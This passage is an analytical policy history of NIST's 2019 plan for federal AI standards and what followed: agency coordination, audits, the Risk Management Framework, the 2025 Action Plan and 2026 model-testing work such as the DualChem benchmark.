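The order required the plan to identify the government's priority needs for standardisation. NIST listed nine areas, judged how ready they were and set out a long list of desirable characteristics, such as regular updating and clear language. It did not rank the areas by importance to the government, and it favoured both horizontal and vertical standards in its list of characteristics. Ashlock's criticism of the draft therefore also applies to the final plan.

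The plan has no separate section on the opportunities and challenges facing American leadership, but NIST did discuss the main challenges, including bad timing and other governments' use of standards for industrial policy. It warned that standards made without enough American involvement could put US companies and agencies at a disadvantage.

The draft and the final plan differ most clearly on which standards bodies agencies should join. NIST added a sentence stating that the plan "intentionally does not single out any individual SDO for priority attention" (SDO is its abbreviation for a standards body). NIST explained that federal policy leaves each agency to decide where to participate according to its own needs, and that old and new organisations keep starting projects in this fast-moving field, so a list of preferred bodies could soon be out of date.

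Appendix II gives examples of relevant work by SC 42, the joint AI committee of ISO and IEC, and by IEEE, ASTM, the Consumer Technology Association, the International Telecommunication Union and several others. NIST told agencies to consult the appendix when deciding where to participate. During the comment period, IEEE (2019) asked NIST to add seven projects it had approved since late May. The final appendix has eight more IEEE projects than the draft.

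The appendix identifies standards bodies but doesn't specify which ones agencies should join, though the order required this. NIST's first reason explains why it could not make the choice binding, but not why it could not make a suggestion, as it did when it named lead agencies for its recommendations. The second reason is stronger, though a dated list with a plan for revising it would have dealt with the problem.

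Two commenters had asked for something more useful to agencies. CSET wanted NIST to name priority venues, or at least set a timeframe or process for choosing them. The Center for the Governance of AI proposed an appendix listing the bodies and standards that belonged to each cell of NIST's tables, so that an agency interested in safety, for example, could find the right committees. NIST arranged Appendix II by organisation, which makes that search harder.

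After the plan came out, Inside Privacy (2019), a law-firm blog, wrote that NIST had refrained from "making specific recommendations to agencies". This is fair regarding the choice of standards, but it overlooks the actions for which NIST suggested lead agencies. ANSI raised no objection and noted that the plan acknowledged the importance of technical standards and referred to SC 42.

Wiley Rein was more enthusiastic. *NIST’s Plan for Federal AI Standards Points to Industry Involvement* (2019) welcomed a framework that "opens the door for industry leadership" on standards for explainability, bias and safety, with individual agencies driving the work in their own sectors. It advised companies to develop policy positions and make their case to the Departments of Commerce, State and Justice. Wiley Rein was in contact with officials about AI policy, and its advice shows that companies prepared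 to lobby were best placed to use the freedom NIST had left to agencies.

ITI also supported private leadership, but it questioned the order's aim of national advantage. It argued that countries should use standards work to cooperate "for mutual benefit" and that companies should compete through their products. It warned agencies against requiring a single standard in a purchase, because this could exclude better products and raise costs. NIST's advice to choose standards flexibly for regulation and procurement is consistent with that warning, although flexibility also gives suppliers less commercial reason to meet any one standard.

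CSET accepted that industry plays a critical role but wanted the government to concentrate on work companies were likely to neglect, especially safety standards and expensive basic research. Ashlock made a similar case for common protocols that would let many AI services work together, as open standards do for the internet, and suggested the government might lead that work. NIST recommended federal research on trustworthiness, which answers part of CSET's concern, but it did not name safety as an area where agencies should lead if companies failed to act.

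## What became of the recommendations

Congress took up the plan sixteen months after NIST submitted it. In a report accompanying the spending law of December 2020, a House committee encouraged NIST to carry out the recommendations "as appropriate" and gave the Department of Commerce 180 days to report on its progress. NIST's *A Report to Congress* is dated 1 March 2022, about eight months after that deadline and more than a year after Copan left office.

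NIST covered all four recommendations in the report, but it was assessing its own work and listed activities more often than results.

### Coordination and the career path

The first recommendation, on knowledge, leadership and coordination among agencies, had the most direct results. The White House subcommittee on machine learning and AI created the post of Standards Coordinator, as NIST had proposed, and chose Elham Tabassi, chief of staff of NIST's Information Technology Laboratory, who had helped write the plan. Her duties follow the plan closely and include collecting information on which areas to prioritise. NIST did not name any in its report.

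An AI Standards Coordination Working Group started in April 2021 under the Interagency Committee on Standards Policy. Agencies use it to share their needs and coordinate the government's positions on draft standards. NIST also created a post of associate director for IT standardization, whose holder would help run much of its future work on AI standards.

Tabassi sent agencies a questionnaire, and their answers are the report's best evidence of whether the plan was working. Nearly all agencies considered AI relevant to their operations or missions, but their direct participation in AI standards work was minimal. Some saw value in doing more but lacked the resources. The agencies consistently said that serious participation required support from senior leaders.

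NIST gave no participation figures and no earlier survey to compare with, so the answers can't show whether participation had grown since 2019. They do suggest that the order's lack of funding was an obstacle.

The career path made less progress. The House committee had adopted NIST's idea that promotion should reward standards work, and directed NIST to develop such a path in consultation with the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency. In March 2022, several agencies were still reviewing their options, and NIST was working with OPM on an "occupational series", an official category of federal jobs, for AI.

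The AI in Government Act of 2020 separately required the personnel office to create or update such a series. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, checked on this in *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) and continued to track it. By May 2024 the personnel office had estimated the number of AI jobs and made a forecast, but it had not created or updated a series. In a later report, also titled *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), GAO counted four of its 35 recommendations as implemented by July 2025, not including the one on the series.

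Even a finished series would meet only part of the 2019 recommendation. It would classify AI jobs, but an official's work on a standards committee might still not count toward promotion.

### Research, partnerships and foreign governments

Under the second recommendation, on research into trustworthiness, NIST reported new projects on explainable AI, bias, security, user trust and evaluation. Its staff wrote papers on measuring users' trust in an AI system, identifying and managing bias, and classifying attacks on machine learning. NIST also began a series of workshops in August 2020, partly to agree on terms that standards committees could use. Some of this continued older work, since Romine had already described NIST's research on explainable AI in June 2019.

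The National Science Foundation launched a grant programme, the National AI Research Institutes, in October 2019. It made awards in August 2020 and July 2021, including one for trustworthy AI in climate science. In its 2021 call for proposals, the foundation asked for NIST's involvement in an institute on trustworthy AI. The programme was launched only two months after NIST submitted the plan, so the foundation had probably begun preparing the programme earlier. NIST did not show that the plan led to the programme.

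The third recommendation concerned partnerships with companies and universities. The National Science Foundation jointly funded research on fairness with Amazon and on AI's social effects with the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit. NIST worked with companies on common terms for attacks on machine learning. It also listed a General Services Administration planning tool that helps organisations decide how to invest in AI, though the tool's connection to partnerships on standards is hard to see.

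NIST's account of the fourth recommendation, on international engagement, includes at least one item that the plan can't have caused. NIST credited the United States with championing the OECD's AI principles, but the country had endorsed them before the plan existed. The United States later became a founding member of the Global Partnership on AI, a group of governments and experts, and signed a declaration with Britain on AI research in September 2020. In March 2021, NIST helped the State Department write a report to Congress on developing AI standards with allies.

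NIST was also about to begin a year-long study of China's role in international standards bodies over the previous ten years. It would examine how many leadership posts China held, how good its contributions were and whether standards were being designed to favour its interests. The study had a clearer link to the plan, in which NIST had urged agencies to track foreign strategies. The House committee had since directed NIST to do the same.

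### Independent checks on the order

*The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance* (Lawrence, Cui and Ho, 2023) examined how well the government had carried out the 2019 order, a 2020 order on trustworthy AI in government, and the AI in Government Act. The Stanford researchers went through the texts line by line, identified 45 requirements, and searched public documents in October and November 2022 for evidence that each had been implemented. They could verify implementation of fewer than 40 percent.

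The researchers also checked whether agencies with regulatory powers had submitted the plans that the 2019 order required. They looked at 41 agencies and found that around 88 percent of those likely to be covered had not submitted one.

Lawrence and colleagues relied on public material, so they may have missed work that agencies did not announce. They argued that agencies lacked expertise, staff and committed leaders, and that vague instructions made these problems worse. GAO supported the point about instructions, finding that the White House science office had not told agencies which of them had to submit the regulatory plans.

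GAO's 2023 report covered 23 civilian agencies but not the Department of Defense, which GAO had recently reviewed separately. GAO compared the agencies' lists of AI uses with federal guidance, checked their progress against selected requirements and interviewed officials. Ten agencies had met all the requirements specific to them, twelve had met some, and one was exempt.

GAO credited the Department of Commerce with fully meeting its requirement on standards because NIST had produced the plan. It did not check whether other agencies had acted on it. Neither study measured progress on the plan's 18 actions, which no agency had to take. But if agencies often failed to carry out binding requirements, or at least to show that they had, there is little reason to expect that they followed voluntary recommendations more often.

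### The AI Risk Management Framework

In 2019, NIST considered risk management too immature for immediate standards work and recommended research on it. The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which became law on 1 January 2021 as part of the annual defence act, then gave NIST two years to develop a voluntary framework for managing the risks of AI systems. NIST released the AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023.

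The act required NIST to include in the framework methods for developing trustworthy systems, assessing them and reducing their risks. NIST also had to provide case studies and draw on voluntary consensus standards, and it could not require the use of particular products. The framework isn't a voluntary consensus standard as Circular A-119 defines the term, because a government agency wrote it, but its use is also voluntary.

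The framework's legal basis is therefore the act, and its connection with the 2019 plan is looser. In its report to Congress, NIST listed the act's instructions among the steps taken on the first recommendation, which shows that it saw the two as related but not that Congress got the idea from the plan. NIST's web page *AI Congressional Mandates, Executive Orders and Actions*, updated in March 2026, names the principles in Trump's December 2020 order on trustworthy AI in government as another source for the framework's content.

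Congress also told NIST to establish common definitions for aspects of trustworthiness in the framework. The properties Congress named, as GAO lists them, differ considerably from those in the plan's main list.

| Where the property appears | Properties |
|---|---|
| Both the plan and the act | Explainability, safety, security |
| The plan only | Accuracy, reliability, resiliency, objectivity, accountability |
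| The act only | Transparency, privacy, robustness, fairness, bias, ethics, validation, verification, interpretability |

The difference matters most for fairness and privacy. In 2019 NIST declined to add fairness to its list and removed privacy from it, but the law later required NIST to define both. The other differences matter less because NIST could add accuracy or accountability to the act's open-ended list, and the plan refers to robustness alongside trustworthiness.

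Congress came closer to NIST's original wording in the CHIPS Act of 2022. The act directed NIST to support standards that improve accuracy, explainability, privacy, reliability, robustness, safety and security, and that reduce harmful bias. Apart from bias, these are the properties in the main list of NIST's July 2019 draft, including the two that NIST dropped in August. The match may be a coincidence, because all of these terms were common in discussions of AI.

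### The 2024 plan for global engagement

President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 required NIST to write another plan, this time for promoting and developing AI standards around the world. NIST again began with a public request for information, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. The 2024 plan partly overlaps with the fourth recommendation of 2019, but NIST wrote it because the order required it.

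Trump rescinded that order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he ordered a review of actions taken under it. According to NIST, a fact sheet accompanying the new order cited a NIST plan to strengthen engagement in AI technical standards. This was probably the 2019 plan, which Trump had commissioned.

### NIST's assignments since 2025

The 2019 order has outlasted Biden's 2023 order. In September 2025, GAO described it as still in effect, and NIST's March 2026 list marks the 2023 order as rescinded but not the 2019 one. That the order is still in effect makes little practical difference to NIST's work on standards, because NIST completed its assignment under section 6(d) when it submitted the plan. All ten current government-wide AI requirements that GAO found for the Department of Commerce and its AI advisory committee came from acts of Congress.

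The White House gave NIST new tasks in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, and ANSI's *White House Releases New AI Action Plan* (2025) lists those on standards. NIST was to bring together companies, researchers and public bodies to speed up national AI standards in fields such as health care, energy and agriculture, and to measure how much AI raises productivity in those fields. It was also to help write security standards for data centres and include AI in standards for responding to cyber incidents.

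The White House named three sectors, though only as examples, which partly supplied the priorities that NIST had not set in 2019. The international goal also resembles the older plan but is more openly competitive, since American officials were to use their position in standards bodies to "counter authoritarian influence".

The Action Plan also called on NIST to revise the Risk Management Framework, according to GovCIO Media's *NIST Explains What's Next for Federal AI Standards*. In January 2026, Martin Stanley of NIST described separate work on "overlays", which adapt the government's existing catalogue of security controls to AI. The overlays follow the approach Microsoft and ITI asked NIST to take in 2019, which was to build on existing information technology standards.

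The 2019 plan's warning about timing has held up well. At a conference in May 2026, Jesse Dunietz, who leads NIST's policy work on AI standards, said the standards community had "barely got our hands around" how to evaluate older predictive systems. GovCIO Media's *As Agentic AI Emerges, NIST Rethinks How Standards Keep Up* also quotes him saying that organisations still use those systems widely. Meanwhile, companies had started to adopt AI agents, which carry out tasks with less supervision. Seven years after NIST wrote the plan, committees were still working out how to assess the kind of AI that NIST had mostly had in mind.

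### Testing advanced models

Much of NIST's newer work is testing AI models rather than taking part in standards committees. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation began under Biden as the AI Safety Institute. In 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI.

FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes one of the center's projects, DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve good or harmful purposes. The center worked on it with the company Scale AI to measure "uplift", the help a model gives someone beyond what that person already knows. Scale tested roughly 30 models. They were generally about 50 percent accurate, and the best reached about 67 percent. Models usually answered even when they recognised a question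 as potentially dangerous.

The government chose chemistry as the subject of DualChem, and Scale withheld the questions so that developers could not train models on them. This secrecy conflicts with the Center for Democracy & Technology's 2019 request that the public be able to read the standards used to judge AI. DualChem also came from one company and one agency rather than an open committee.

NIST was more open about the method behind such tests. On 24 November 2026 it released a draft guide, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, and allowed 90 days for comments, compared with 17 days for the draft plan in 2019.

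Other parts of NIST have also expanded their testing. In July 2026 the institute launched AI Technology Evaluation, a programme that grades models using NIST's own unreleased data (Kelley 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). The first phase covers quantum science, genomics and public safety (Bennet 2026, *NIST Launches New Testbed Program to Evaluate AI Model Performance*). The programme resembles the testbeds that OpenAI and CSET requested in 2019, but it more likely came from the CHIPS Act, in which Congress directed NIST to establish testbeds, than from the plan.

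In June 2026, Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI and security. It calls for a benchmarking process to assess models' cyber capabilities and determine which ones count as "covered frontier models". NIST is among the agencies that must be consulted on this process, as ANSI explains in *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* (2026). Developers may then give the government early access to those models, but the order creates no licence or approval requirement.

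The process under the 2026 order resembles NIST's 2019 recommendation that the government "spur" benchmarking, but its purpose is different. Copan presented measurement mainly as a way to build public confidence so that people would adopt AI. Under the order, officials would use it to find models capable enough to raise security concerns.

### The dispute over NIST's role

Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, has argued that NIST should return to standards and measurement. His argument fits the functions Congress gave the institute. An agency that also judges whether particular products are safe could find it harder to work with companies as a neutral partner.

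But measuring a model is hard to separate from judging its safety. DualChem is a measurement, and its results bear directly on whether a model's safeguards work. Kratsios's principle therefore doesn't determine which of the center's tests should continue, or whether the government should publish the results.

By late 2026, the US center for AI safety had stopped releasing its findings on the safety of AI systems, according to Garance Burke's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News. In August, Congress began asking why. The center had no permanent director, and its annual allocation was $10 million, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Two former officials told Burke that the White House had asked the center's staff to report to it informally.

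The critics Burke quoted raised concerns that support keeping an independent testing body, though they were not responding to Kratsios. They feared officials might alter or suppress findings to suit the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a science policy group, wanted nonpartisan experts to carry out policy in the public interest. Others thought closer contact with Trump could bring the center more influence and perhaps more money.

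Independence also matters for ordinary measurement, because companies and agencies cannot rely on a NIST test unless they know that officials would publish an unwelcome result.
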